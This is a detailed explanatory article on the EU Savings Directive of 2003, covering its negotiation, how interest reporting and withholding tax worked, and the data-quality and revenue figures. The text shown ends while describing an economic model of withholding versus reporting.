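# The EU Savings Directive: the first automatic exchange of bank interest data and its lessons for AI compute reporting

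## Why interest earned abroad escaped tax, and what EU states agreed in 2003

The EU Savings Directive (Council Directive 2003/48/EC of 3 June 2003) covered interest that people earned in one member state while living in another. It required banks in most member states to report that interest to their own tax authority, which passed the report on to the tax authority where the saver lived. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could instead have their banks deduct a tax from the interest without naming the saver. The rules applied from 1 July 2005, and a directive of November 2015 repealed them. Governments had argued for fourteen years before agreeing on a text, and many of its seemingly odd provisions are concessions to individual governments.

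### Taxing savers where they live

Countries generally tax their residents on interest wherever the bank is, which is called residence taxation. This is fairly easy to enforce at home, because the tax office can get information from the bank. According to an OECD survey of 82 countries at the end of 2005, summarised in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014), many countries required banks to send tax data on their customers to the authorities routinely. A bank abroad has no such duty to the saver's tax office. If the saver doesn't declare the interest, the office depends on a foreign government to report it. The two countries need a legal basis for this, usually a treaty, and the foreign tax authority must have access to bank records. Bank secrecy laws, which forbid banks to disclose their customers' affairs, could block that access.

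Switzerland was one of the few countries in the survey that never helped in cases of simple evasion. Its authorities lifted bank secrecy only for conduct that was a crime under Swiss law, and failing to declare income was a crime only if the saver had also used false documents or something similar. Switzerland levied a 35% tax on interest from Swiss sources, and in principle foreigners paid it too. A well-known way for them to avoid it was to ask the Swiss bank to act as agent and place the money with a bank outside Switzerland, which made the interest count as foreign. Johannesen, using Swiss central bank figures, reports that around 90% of foreign-owned deposits in Swiss banks took this form.

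Germans often put money in Luxembourg and Switzerland to avoid high taxes at home, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1999) noted. For example, a woman in Trier with €200,000 in a Luxembourg account paying 4% would earn €8,000 a year in interest, which Luxembourg would not tax. At a German tax rate of 40%, she would owe Germany €3,200, even if Germany did not know about the account. But if she did not declare the interest, bank secrecy would keep her tax office from finding out, and she would keep the €3,200 each year. Even if the Luxembourg bank paid only 3%, she would earn €6,000 untaxed, more than the €4,800 she would have after tax from a German account paying 4%.

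The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive to ensure a minimum of effective taxation* (1998) made the economic argument that savers were choosing where to invest by the chance of escaping tax, when they should have been comparing the investments on their merits. It also argued on grounds of fairness between kinds of income that the lost revenue made it harder to lower taxes on work, and that governments under pressure to balance their budgets could less and less afford the loss.

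Capital controls had once made it hard to move savings abroad. European governments dismantled these controls during the 1980s, and a directive of 24 June 1988 (88/361/EEC) made it possible to free capital movements completely. Savers could therefore legally open an account in Luxembourg, and broke the law only if they failed to declare the interest. The Commission expected the single currency to make saving across borders easier still.

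### Exchange on request, automatic exchange and withholding tax

Under *exchange on request*, a tax authority sends data only when another authority asks about a named case. The saver in Trier has little to fear from this, because her tax office would have to suspect her before it could ask, and it does not know about her account. A 1977 directive gave EU states a basis for exchanging tax information, but it allowed a state to give information only to states that could give the same in return. The Commission concluded in 1998 that exchange on request alone would give no assurance that anyone could tax interest earned abroad.

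*Automatic exchange* means that tax authorities send each other data on a fixed schedule, without a request about any particular person. Luxembourg would regularly send Germany a list of the interest that German residents had earned there, and her name would be on it. A government must first get this data from its banks, so automatic exchange is incompatible with bank secrecy, at least for customers from abroad.

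A *withholding tax* preserves bank secrecy. The bank deducts the tax from the interest before paying the saver and, in the version discussed here, does not name her. The treasury receives some money, but German tax authorities still do not learn of the account. The Commission meant the deduction as a first instalment, but recognised that it would be the only tax paid on the interest by anyone who kept hiding it. A low rate would leave evasion worthwhile, while a high one might drive savings out of the Community.

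For a government with banking secrecy to defend, the choice between reporting and withholding was therefore about much more than administration.

### Why each state had a veto

Every member state had to agree to the Savings Directive because it was based on Article 94 of the EC Treaty, which required unanimity. The British government has published the directive's text as *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings*, and the Council of the European Union's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2003) lists the voting rule as unanimity. The Council, in which national ministers vote, could pass much other single-market law by qualified majority, but not tax law.

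The same page of that record shows that, on the day they adopted the Savings Directive, ministers also adopted a decision on computerised tracking of goods that bear excise duty. Ireland and the United Kingdom voted against it and Luxembourg abstained, but it passed because it needed only a qualified majority. The two opponents argued unsuccessfully that the decision was really a tax measure and so could not rest on Article 95, the treaty article for internal-market measures, which excludes tax provisions. The Savings Directive, by contrast, was indisputably about tax, so it needed unanimity, and any one of the fifteen finance ministers could block it.

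Four governments had particular reasons to do so.

Luxembourg had the most to lose. A mid-1990s news item from European Sources Online described Luxembourg's zero tax on savings and its banking secrecy as the basis of the country's wealth. Luxembourg feared that the money would move to Switzerland, and it wanted the Swiss to accept the same obligations before it made any concessions.

Austria also defended banking secrecy. In 2000 its government told the other states that, for constitutional reasons, it could not lift secrecy for non-residents for the time being. It also meant to keep its final withholding tax for residents, which settled their tax liability.

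Belgium's position is less clear. European Sources Online's *Commission supports investment tax rate of 20%* reported that Belgium and Germany welcomed the Commission's plan in 1998 because both were losing revenue on what their citizens held in Luxembourg. Yet Bower, writing about the deal of January 2003, counts Belgium with Austria and Luxembourg among the states that argued strongly for their tradition of banking secrecy. The two accounts are compatible, since Belgium could object to Luxembourg's secrecy and still want to keep its own.

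The United Kingdom objected to an EU-wide withholding tax, not to reporting. It expected the tax to drive business out of London, above all the trade in Eurobonds, which are bonds that borrowers sell to investors internationally. In a statement that Baroness Jay read to the House of Lords, Tony Blair said such a tax would seriously damage the City and be useless against evasion (Hansard, 2000). Jay said Britain had stood alone against the fourteen other member states only six months before. Blair described the other side as wanting to force a withholding tax on every country. That description fits the Commission's first plan, of 1989, much better than its second, of 1998, under which Britain could have chosen to report. Britain still opposed the second plan, although the Commission had redesigned it with Eurobonds in mind. The new plan moved the duty from the borrower to the *paying agent*,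 the bank or other business that pays the interest to the saver, and it covered only individuals who lived in another member state, whereas institutions held most Eurobonds.

### From the first proposal to Feira, 1989 to 2000

The 1988 capital directive had provided for tax proposals to accompany the opening of borders. The European Commission set them out in *Tax measures to be adopted by the Community* (1989), dated 8 February. They reached the Council two days later, as the Irish finance minister told parliament in Dáil Éireann's *EC DIRT Proposal* (1989). One draft directive would have introduced a common 15% withholding tax on interest for both residents and non-residents. A second would have amended the 1977 rules on cooperation between tax offices. Britain and Luxembourg rejected the withholding tax, and the German and Belgian presidencies of the Council tried to revive it in 1993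 and 1994 without success. By then capital had been moving freely for years, because governments had opened their borders without first agreeing on tax, and any one of them could block an agreement.

The Commission withdrew the plan on 20 May 1998 and presented a new one the same day. Finance ministers had settled its outline the previous December. Under this "coexistence model", as the Commission called it, each state would choose either to report interest to the saver's home country or to levy a withholding tax of at least 20%, and would apply its choice to residents of all other member states. The Commission reasoned that a state willing to run one system often had difficulties with the other, so insisting on a single system would produce no agreement. A saver with an account in a withholding state could avoid the tax by presenting a certificate from her home tax office showing that it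 knew about the interest.

This did not satisfy everyone either, and in December 1999 EU leaders meeting in Helsinki handed the question to a high-level working group. They endorsed the principle that all EU residents should pay the tax due on all their savings income. At Santa Maria da Feira in Portugal on 19 and 20 June 2000, the European Council (2000), the meeting of heads of state and government, made reporting the ultimate objective for the whole EU. Withholding became temporary, and states that used it were to switch to reporting no later than seven years after the directive entered into force. Before adopting anything, the EU would seek equivalent measures from the United States, Switzerland and four small European states, and the same measures in the member states' dependent territories. The Council would then decide by the end of 2002, again by unanimity.

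Blair told Parliament that all fifteen countries had accepted exchange of information as the way forward, but the statements attached to the conclusions are more guarded. Austria and Luxembourg reserved the right to withhold tax instead of reporting interest, and Belgium, Greece and Portugal had not yet decided. Austria recorded its constitutional objection. Luxembourg stated that "equivalent measures" abroad had to include exchange of information, which meant it would not have to report unless Switzerland did. Ten other governments wanted reporting to begin within five years of adoption, not seven years after entry into force. Britain kept its veto in case the talks with non-EU countries failed.

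### The agreement of 2003

In July 2001 the Commission made a new proposal, which named Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg as the only states that would withhold tax and kept the limit of seven years. Swiss banking secrecy remained the obstacle, and on 11 December 2002 a meeting of Ecofin, the Council of finance ministers, ended without a result after some twelve hours of bilateral talks, as Agence Europe's *Following breakdown in Wednesday's talks, "financial package" decision put back* (2002) reported. Greece, which took over the presidency in January, then offered a compromise that would let the three states keep their secrecy for an unspecified time.

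Ministers accepted it in substance on 21 January 2003, as the Council of the European Union's *Tax Package* (2003) records. Twelve states would begin automatic exchange on 1 January 2004. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg would instead levy a withholding tax and share the revenue with the savers' home countries. The agreement replaced the seven-year limit with conditions on what Switzerland and other non-EU countries would agree to, and the Council had to decide unanimously that those countries had met them. This was the three holdouts' biggest gain, because the exemption, which had an end date under the Feira deal, could now last as long as Switzerland refused to meet the conditions.

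Every member state accepted automatic reporting as the final aim, and twelve of them would start with it. The other three could withhold tax instead for a transitional period, as could outside countries and territories under parallel agreements. Countries about to join the EU had to report from the start. The directive covered only interest that a paying agent in one member state paid to an individual resident in another. It excluded pensions, insurance benefits and interest paid to companies. There was a case for this narrow scope, since a bank can find out cheaply whether its customer is a private person and where that person lives, and the rules would hardly affect the bond market, which institutions dominated.

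Ministers had promised formal adoption by March, but Italy then used its veto to block the tax package until the other states gave way over fines for exceeding EU milk quotas. On 3 June 2003 they agreed to let the fines be paid over fourteen years without interest. Press reports differ on the sum: The Irish Times' *EU finance ministers do deal on savings tax* gives €648 million, while Agence Europe's *Council agreement on Italian milk quotas and tax package* (2003) gives €1.486 billion. Belgium, which had applied only eight days earlier, obtained a promise of Council approval for its tax regime for co-ordination centres. Austria made its consent subject to its parliament's approval, because automatic exchange would require a constitutional change. The directive passed the same day. Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner for tax, said afterwards that the Italian episode showed why national vetoes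 on some tax questions had to end.

The start date slipped twice, to 1 January 2005 and then to 1 July 2005, because the outside countries and territories needed more time to bring their own measures into force.

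## How a bank's report reached the saver's tax office

Suppose the woman in Trier had kept her €200,000 in Metz, France, instead of in Luxembourg. France was one of the 22 member states that had to exchange information from the start, in July 2005. At 4% interest, the bank in Metz would have credited her with €8,000 in 2006. The directive's text, published as *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings*, sets out how that interest had to be reported.

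### Who had to report

Under Article 4(1), a paying agent was any business that paid interest to the saver, or secured its payment, for the saver's immediate benefit. It could be the borrower itself or a firm that the borrower or the saver had engaged to make the payment. On a deposit account, the bank in Metz is the borrower, so it is also the paying agent. If the woman keeps a Brazilian company's bonds at the same bank, and the bank collects the interest and credits it to her, the bank is the paying agent for that interest too. Under Article 1(2), it did not matter where the borrower was. France could therefore require the bank, which already knew the customer, to report the Brazilian interest even if France had no power over the Brazilian company.

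The bank could normally treat the person it paid as the beneficial owner. If it had information suggesting that this person held the money for someone else, it had to take reasonable steps to identify the beneficial owner. If it could not, it reported the person it had paid as the beneficial owner (Article 2(2)).

A paying agent reported to the state where it was "established", a word that the directive left undefined. The European Commission's *Ad hoc report on the correct and effective application of Council Directive* (2011), which collected member states' answers to a questionnaire, shows that nine of them decided this at least partly by where a firm was managed, while five considered only where it was registered. In principle, a bank registered in one country and run from another could have had to report to both states or to neither. The Commission concluded that states and banks understood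 and correctly applied the rules for the ordinary case, in which a bank pays its own customer, unlike the rules for trusts and other entities that receive interest.

### Establishing who the saver was and where she lived

Article 3 required less proof of identity for old customers than for new ones. If a saver had opened her account before 1 January 2004, the bank needed only her name and address, which it could take from its files, including records collected under the 1991 money-laundering rules. If she had opened it on or after that date, the bank had to take her details from her passport or official identity card. It also had to record her tax identification number if her home state had given her one. If the number did not appear on any of the papers she presented, the bank could record her date and place of birth instead.

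The start of the exchange was delayed to July 2005 but the cut-off for identification did not change, so by then banks had been applying the fuller standard to new customers for eighteen months. Most accounts that paid interest in the first years were presumably opened before the cut-off, and reports on those might identify the saver only by name and address.

The bank treated her as living in the country of her permanent address. For newer customers, it took the address from their passport or identity card or, if necessary, from another document. Customers who had an EU passport but said they lived outside the EU had to produce a certificate of tax residence from the country they named. If they had none, the bank had to treat them as residents of the state that had issued the passport. If the woman had opened her account in 2005 with a German passport and an address in Dubai, but no certificate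 from Dubai, the bank would have reported her to Germany.

Passports were a poor source of addresses. Austria told the Commission that almost no member state printed the permanent address on its passports or identity cards. Eleven states did not require banks to get written confirmation that an address on such a document was still correct. For older accounts, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and Slovenia did not require a bank to update a customer's residence under the directive when it recorded a new permanent address for anti-money-laundering purposes. Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal and Sweden generally did not require banks to disregard a passport address even when the customer had official proof of tax residence in a different member state. As a result, a report could go to the wrong tax office and never reach the right one.

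### What the report contained

Article 8 listed the minimum information a report had to contain. The bank in Metz had to give the woman's identity and residence, its own name and address, her account number, and the amount of interest. If there was no account number, the bank had to identify the security that had produced the interest.

The list did not include the account balance. The woman's tax office would learn of the €8,000 in interest but could only guess at the capital, which would be €200,000 at an interest rate of 4% and €400,000 at 2%. An account that earned no interest during the year would produce no report. These gaps mattered because the capital might itself be income that the saver had never declared. The Commission later asked tax administrations whether the reports had led them to investigate where the money came from, and most replied that they had not used the data in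 this way or did not know the results.

The directive divided interest into several categories, such as interest credited to an account, interest accumulated on a bond before its sale, and income from investment funds. For a sale, the bank could report either the income or the entire proceeds. If a saver sold a bond for €50,000, of which €1,000 was accumulated interest, one bank might report €1,000 and another €50,000, and both would have complied. A state could also drop the categories and have its banks report just two totals, one for interest or income and one for sale proceeds. These options gave governments some freedom to fit the reports to their existing systems, but made the results much harder to add up.

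### When the bank did not know what a fund held

A bank knows how much interest it credits to a deposit, but it may know much less about an investment fund, which can hold bonds, shares and other assets. Article 6 of the directive set out what the bank should assume in that case.

If a fund paid out income and the bank had no information about how much of it came from interest, Article 6(2) treated the whole payment as interest. The bank would then report a €1,000 payment as €1,000 of interest, even if the fund held mostly shares.

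Income from the sale of fund units counted only if the fund had more than 40% of its assets in debt, a threshold that fell to 25% in 2011. Under Article 6(3), a bank that had no information about the percentage had to assume that it was above the threshold. If the bank also could not work out the saver's gain, it had to treat the entire proceeds as income. So if the woman had bought units for €28,000 and sold them for €30,000, a bank with no information would have reported €30,000, fifteen times her real gain.

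A bank could therefore always complete its report, and it gained nothing by staying ignorant about a fund. The saver bore the consequences of an inflated figure. But where the state reported interest instead of withholding tax, the figure was only a starting point for her tax office, and she could presumably show what she had really earned. Fund managers with customers abroad had a reason to publish what their funds held. A missing tax number, however, left neither the saver nor the bank worse off. If the number was not on her papers, the bank used her date and place of birth instead.

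Banks complained about the work of classifying fund sales but found most of the rest routine. In a study for the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document presenting an evaluation for the second review* (2012), the consultancy Deloitte estimated that reporting on individuals cost paying agents €114 million a year across the EU, excluding Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg. The estimate is rough because few paying agents took part. Most of those that did already held the information because of money-laundering rules, domestic law or their own business practice. The Commission put the cost at 1.2% of the interest and sale proceeds reported, but it was nearer 5% of the interest alone.

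### From one tax authority to the other

Article 9 required the French authority to send the woman's record to Germany automatically. States had to send such records at least once a year, within six months of the end of the tax year in the paying agent's country. France's tax year ended on 31 December, so it had until the end of June 2007 to report interest from 2006. A record of interest credited in January 2006 might reach her tax office almost eighteen months later, but no German official had to suspect her before France sent it.

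Article 9(3) of the Savings Directive stopped states from refusing to send interest reports on any of the grounds allowed by the 1977 directive on mutual assistance. Article 8 of the 1977 directive let a state withhold information that its laws or administrative practice prevented it from collecting for its own purposes. A state could also refuse if the information would disclose a commercial or professional secret, or if the other state could not supply the same kind of information in return. Without Article 9(3), a government could have agreed to automatic exchange and then cited its own bank secrecy law as a reason to send nothing.

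States sent the data over a shared mail channel, in a common electronic format they had adapted from an OECD standard. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council in accordance with Article 18* (2008), all the exchanges of 2006 and 2007 took place on time and without technical problems. The contents of the files were less satisfactory.

### How much the states reported

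*Tax Co-ordination in Europe* (Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, 2009), by two European Commission economists, tabulates the first official figures. The table gives combined interest and sale proceeds, in millions of euros, for some of the larger reporting states and for Denmark and Sweden.

| Reporting state | July–December 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 9,132 | no figure | no figure |
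| France | 568 | 2,020 | 2,485 |
| Italy | 281 | 1,616 | 1,210 |
| Germany | 661 | 1,392 | 942 |
| Ireland | 259 | 771 | 1,901 |
| Netherlands | 108 | 800 | no figure |
| Spain | 488 | 423 | 257 |
| Denmark | no figure | 1 | 693 |
| Sweden | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The British figure for 2005 covers the period up to 5 April 2006, the end of the British tax year. Luxembourg levied the withholding tax but also appears in the full table, with €4.2 billion in 2006 from savers who had chosen voluntary disclosure.

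This series has no 2007 figure for half of the twenty-four states that exchanged information that year. A state without a figure may still have sent information. Sweden never gave the Commission a total, but other member states recorded what they had received from it. The European Commission's *Taxation of savings* (2008) explained that neither the directive nor the savings agreements required anyone to supply statistics, and that some governments were unwilling to provide all of them or to let others see them. Ministers agreed on a list of statistics only in May 2008, almost three years after the exchange had begun.

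Some of the missing states appear in a second series, which splits the amounts by the categories of Article 8. Germany, France and Italy supplied only the two totals, Hungary supplied only the split, and several countries supplied both. Where a state supplied both, the figures should have agreed, and Hemmelgarn and Nicodème found that they usually did. But Denmark reported €1.16 million for 2006 in one series and €415.31 million in the other, and the Dutch figures for late 2005 were €108 million and €321 million. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème saw such discrepancies as signs that the system was still new. The Commission's later tables give Denmark's 2006 total as €415.31 million, so the lower figure was evidently the mistake.

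More seriously, the totals mixed income with capital. The European Commission published revised figures in its 2012 evaluation and, for the first time, separated interest from sale proceeds. These are the amounts for all member states, again in millions of euros.

| | July–December 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and sale proceeds | 12,661 | 12,263 | 38,949 | 16,710 | 9,894 |
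| United Kingdom's share of that total | 9,132 | 485 | 24,425 | 3,357 | 808 |
| Interest income alone | 1,019 | 2,651 | 3,561 | 2,390 | 2,317 |

The 2007 peak was mostly due to bookkeeping. About €23.4 billion of it was sale proceeds that Britain reported to Germany. Likewise, only €294 million of Britain's €9.1 billion for the first period was interest. If a state switched between reporting gross proceeds and net gains from one year to the next, its total would jump or collapse even though savers had done nothing different. Interest alone varied far less, and a fall in deposit rates after the 2008 financial crisis would explain some of the decline at the end.

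Later that year, the European Commission's *Concrete ways to reinforce the fight against tax fraud and tax evasion* (2012) put the average number of records exchanged at more than four million a year, representing €20 billion of savings income. Each record covered one payment to one beneficial owner, so a saver who received several payments appeared several times. The table's totals for 2006 to 2009, which include sale proceeds, average €19.5 billion a year, while interest alone averaged €2.7 billion. This suggests that the Commission counted sale proceeds as income.

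### Whether the reports were complete

Because a large volume of records could still leave out many savers, the Commission estimated how much interest each state should have reported. It took European Central Bank data on the deposits that euro-area households held in banks in other member states, applied average interest rates, and compared the result with the interest each state had reported to euro-area countries. Complete reporting should exceed 100% of the estimate, because the directive also covered interest on bonds. The Commission treated figures consistently well below 70% as a reason to inquire further.

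From 2006 to 2009, the United Kingdom averaged 13%, Portugal 27% and Romania 36%. Seven member states fell below 70% and sixteen exceeded 100%, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council in accordance with Article 18* (2012). Portugal's rate climbed from 2% to 75% in four years, which looks like a slow start. The British shortfall is harder to dismiss, because Britain reached only 15% to 65%, depending on the year, even when the Commission assumed that overnight deposits and repurchase agreements paid no interest.

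But the test was crude. Italy averaged 959% and Sweden more than 4,700%, and in some countries the central bank had only estimated how much of the deposits belonged to households, so a result of 110% does not prove that every bank reported. The number of savers that many states reported also swung from year to year while households' cross-border deposits were fairly stable, which is further evidence of gaps.

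Most governments relied on banks to follow the official guidelines. Only Denmark, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom said they had audited paying agents because of poor-quality reports. Italy had done 60 of these audits, and it checked more often near its borders. All the states that answered the questionnaire, except Denmark and Sweden, had penalties for paying agents that broke the rules, and Hungary, Italy and Luxembourg had statistics showing they had imposed them.

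The Commission recommended that each state keep a register of its paying agents, compare their reports from year to year and follow up any large changes. Without a register, a tax authority that receives nothing from a bank cannot easily tell whether the bank has no foreign savers or has failed to report them.

### Whether tax offices could find the taxpayer

Once the record from Metz arrived in Germany, the tax office had to match it to one of its taxpayers. A tax number would identify the woman, but a name and address might not if the bank had misspelt her name or she had moved.

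Tax administrations reported this difficulty from the beginning, especially in the first year, when many records lacked both a tax number and a date or place of birth. In 2011 the European Commission asked how much of the data remained unusable after the receiving office had tried to repair it, and the answers varied widely. Administrations said that better recording of tax numbers would be a major improvement, and in 2012 the Commission wrote that administrations could match information far better when a record included one. Portugal complained that the records it got from Switzerland had neither a tax number nor a date of birth.

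All this evidence suggests that tax numbers helped offices match records, but it consists of what tax administrations told the Commission and does not measure how many more matches the numbers produced. The Commission had wanted counts of the records that offices had and had not processed successfully, but these were among the statistics that states could decline to supply.

Banks and the authorities that collected their reports had to do the work of improving the data, but the benefit went to a tax office in another country. The European Commission had urged tax authorities since 2006 to check reports before sending them on, but by 2011 only about half did so. Most of the administrations that received poor data had not raised the problem with the country that sent it. The European Banking Federation, commenting on a plan to revise the directive, asked that a tax number count as unavailable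 if it was not on the papers presented by a customer taken on since 2004. The Commission was building an online tool to help banks recognise and check tax numbers, and promised to study a single European number for taxpayers with cross-border business.

Many administrations said they would rather have a flawed record than none, because they could still try to match it against their own databases, so rejecting every incomplete record would not have helped. They also said that data quality had clearly improved, and that the data were much better than those they received under bilateral tax treaties. They credited the common format and procedures.

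Tax offices in different countries used the records in different ways. Italy put them into a database for its regional offices, and Britain fed them into the system it used to select taxpayers for audit. Most member states said they had audited people based on the reports, but most did not know how many or with what result. The few that had tried to measure whether savers now declared more of their foreign interest reported positive results, and the Commission singled out Denmark for checking samples of taxpayers by source of income. Elsewhere, the figures tax offices collected were often too general to separate interest covered by the directive from other income.

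## The withholding tax levied in place of reporting

If a saver in Germany kept her money in Luxembourg, her bank there deducted withholding tax from her interest instead of reporting it, unless she chose otherwise. Banks in Austria, Belgium and most of the financial centres that signed savings agreements with the EU did the same.

### What the bank deducted and who got the money

Under Article 11 of the *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings*, the tax was 15% of the interest from 1 July 2005, when the rules began to apply, 20% from July 2008 and 35% from July 2011. Article 12 let the state that levied the tax keep 25% of the revenue and required it to transfer the other 75% to the saver's home state within six months of the end of the tax year.

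The bank still had to establish who the saver was and where she lived, so that its government would know which country to pay. But the bank did not pass on her name, and Germany received a sum for its residents as a group.

Suppose she had €100,000 in Luxembourg at 4%, which earned €4,000 a year, and that her German tax rate was 40%. If she declared the interest, she would owe €1,600 and keep €2,400. This is what happened if she did not declare it:

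| Rate | Tax withheld | Sent to Germany | Kept by Luxembourg | Left for the saver | German tax still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | €600 | €450 | €150 | €3,400 | €1,000 |
| 20% | €800 | €600 | €200 | €3,200 | €800 |
| 35% | €1,400 | €1,050 | €350 | €2,600 | €200 |

At a 15% withholding rate, hiding the account still saved her €1,000 a year, and Germany got 28% of what she owed. At 35%, hiding it saved her only €200, which a slightly lower interest rate or a higher bank fee could wipe out. If the Luxembourg bank paid 3% interest while German banks paid 4%, evasion stopped being profitable at a withholding rate of 20%, because she would keep €2,400 either way.

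This arithmetic covers only the interest. If the €100,000 was business profit that she had never declared, she had already evaded €40,000 of income tax at the same rate. The withholding tax did not apply to that profit, and Germany could not collect the €40,000 or even learn that it was owed. A saver like her might accept a 35% deduction even if her tax rate at home was only 25%, since declaring the interest could lead the tax office to ask where the capital came from.

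Anonymity also made it harder to correct mistakes. The bank was supposed to tax only the interest on a bond for the time the saver had owned it. If the bank did not know when she had bought the bond, it had to assume she had owned it since its issue, unless she could prove otherwise. The assumptions about investment funds were the same as under reporting, but a saver who wanted to stay anonymous could not ask her tax office to correct an inflated figure.

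The three withholding states were exempt from sending reports, but under Article 10 they still received them from the other member states. Luxembourg, for example, received reports from France on the interest its residents earned there, but reported French residents' interest to France only with their consent.

### How a saver could avoid the deduction

Article 13 required each withholding state to offer at least one of two ways for savers willing to declare their interest to avoid the tax. One was voluntary disclosure, in which the saver authorised her bank to report her interest as a bank in France would have done. Her authorisation covered all the interest that the bank paid her, so she could not disclose one account and hide another at the same bank, though she could open the second account at a different bank.

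The other was a certificate from her home tax office. It listed her name, her address, her tax number or date and place of birth, the name of the bank and the account number. The office had to issue it within two months of her request, and it was valid for up to three years. Through this process, the home office learned about the account but not how much interest it earned.

Luxembourg let savers avoid the tax through either voluntary disclosure or a certificate from their home tax office. According to the European Commission's *evaluation for the second review of the effects of the Council Directive* (2012), Austria had no procedure for voluntary disclosure, so a German with savings in Vienna who wanted to avoid the tax had to get a certificate from her tax office first. Few people seem to have done this. Officials from the member states told the Commission that their administrations had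 issued few certificates or that they preferred other sources of information, and most states had not used the certificates to assess anyone's tax. In 2008 the Commission proposed to stop withholding states from offering only the certificate.

A saver could also let the bank deduct the tax and then declare the interest at home. Under Article 11(4), her home state could still tax the same income. To prevent double taxation, Article 14 required the home state either to credit her with the full amount withheld and repay any excess, or to refund the withholding tax. At the 15% rate, the woman in Trier would owe €1,600, receive a credit of €600 and pay the remaining €1,000. At the 35% rate, a pensioner with the same interest but no tax to pay would get back the whole €1,400.

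Luxembourg kept its quarter of the withheld tax even when the saver declared the interest, so the home state credited more than it had received. In the first case, Germany got €450 from Luxembourg but had to credit €600. It ended up with €1,450, instead of the €1,600 it would have collected if the saver had chosen voluntary disclosure. In the pensioner's case, it received €1,050 and paid out €1,400, a loss of €350.

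The saver needed evidence of the deduction to claim the credit. In 2011 EuroInvestors, a European federation of investors, suggested requiring banks to give each customer a free and timely statement of the tax withheld on each item of income. The Commission thought the idea worth considering but outside the scope of the revision it was then negotiating.

### Which of the outside jurisdictions withheld and which reported

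Fifteen jurisdictions outside the directive's territory applied similar rules under savings agreements. The five European countries (Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Switzerland) all chose to withhold tax. Of the ten dependent and associated territories, six withheld tax (the British Virgin Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey, the Netherlands Antilles, and the Turks and Caicos Islands) and four reported (Anguilla, Aruba, the Cayman Islands and Montserrat).

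Fourteen jurisdictions, including the three member states, withheld tax at the start. According to Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, most international deposits were in two of them, Switzerland and Luxembourg. The territories that reported instead contributed very little. For 2006, the Cayman Islands reported payments of €18 million and Aruba €90,000, while Anguilla and Montserrat supplied no figures. Switzerland, which withheld tax but let savers choose disclosure, reported €549 million that year.

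Under most of these agreements, the outside jurisdictions sent information or a share of withheld tax to the member states and received neither in return. The exceptions were Aruba, the British Virgin Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Montserrat and the Netherlands Antilles.

### How much the tax raised

The Commission published the amounts that the withholding jurisdictions transferred to member states, which were 75% of the tax collected. The table shows the largest contributors, in millions of euros.

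| | July–December 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 77.2 | 255.9 | 298.2 | 348.9 | 265.6 |
| Luxembourg | 35.9 | 124.6 | 153.0 | 174.7 | 123.0 |
| Austria | 9.5 | 44.3 | 59.5 | 67.0 | 49.5 |
| Jersey | 13.3 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 33.6 | 9.9 |
| Belgium | 7.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | no figure | no figure |
| Isle of Man | 13.3 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| All that gave figures | 171.9 | 552.8 | 634.7 | 700.9 | 495.9 |

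Switzerland supplied 46% of the money up to the end of 2007 and Luxembourg 23%. The data are incomplete. Monaco, for example, provided no figures after 2006. Jersey and the Isle of Man have the same amount for late 2005, €13.26 million, which may be a copying error.

Germany received the most, €193 million for the first eighteen months, followed by Italy with €113 million and the United Kingdom with €95 million. Belgium came fourth with €72 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Luxembourg. Over the same period, Belgium transferred only €27 million to other countries. It therefore gained from the tax Luxembourg levied on Belgian savers while keeping its own banks' customers anonymous.

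The transfers can also be used to estimate how much interest was taxed. If Switzerland's €298.2 million for 2007 is exactly the 75% share and relates only to payments made that year, its banks withheld about €398 million of tax on those payments. If every bank charged 15%, they taxed about €2.65 billion of interest. This estimate counts all the taxed amounts as interest, although some will have been gains on bonds and funds, or overstated fund income.

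The same calculation for all the withholding jurisdictions gives about €5.6 billion of income for 2007. Member states reported €3.6 billion of interest to each other that year, including the interest that savers disclosed in Luxembourg. The comparison is rough, because the reports were incomplete and the €3.6 billion leaves out gains on sales. Still, it suggests that withholding, the directive's temporary exception, covered more income than reporting, its main rule.

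When the withholding tax rate rose to 20%, revenue did not rise in proportion. The Swiss transfer for 2009 implies about €1.77 billion of taxed interest, a third less than in 2007. The Commission thought falling interest rates were probably part of the reason. But its table shows that the average rate on household deposits in the euro area fell only from 3.04% to 2.84% between those years, which would explain little of the drop. Rates on the short-term deposits common in Swiss banks may have fallen further. Johannesen found that EU residents had also cut their Swiss deposits in response to the directive.

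### How many savers chose disclosure

Luxembourg's banks reported €6.3 billion for 2007, while the country's withholding tax implied roughly €1.4 billion of interest. These totals alone do not show that savers there chose to disclose four-fifths of the money.

But the €6.3 billion includes the proceeds of sales, and interest alone came to €368 million. On that measure, savers disclosed about a fifth of the interest they earned in Luxembourg and paid the anonymous tax on the rest. The true share disclosed may be somewhat higher, because only the taxed amount includes gains on sales.

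Germany offered an amnesty for tax evasion from the end of 2003 until April 2005. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème suggest that people who had used it later chose disclosure because their tax office already knew about the account.

In 2009, the first full year of the 20% withholding tax, disclosed interest fell to €103 million, about a ninth of the Luxembourg total. The higher rate should have made disclosure more attractive, especially to savers with low tax rates at home. One year of such erratic data is not conclusive, but it does not suggest that the increase of five percentage points led many savers to disclose hidden accounts.

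### Why a financial centre might prefer to withhold

Economists had begun to study the choice between withholding and reporting before the directive applied. *Incentives and Information Exchange in International Taxation* (Keen and Ligthart, 2004) examines it with a model of two neighbouring countries, one with a smaller population. Each person has one unit of savings. Saving at home is free, while saving abroad has a cost that rises with the person's distance from the border. This cost represents all the trouble of using a foreign bank. Both countries charge the same fixed tax on savings their residents keep at home. Each country chooses its own tax on foreigners' savings and aims to raise as much revenue as possible.

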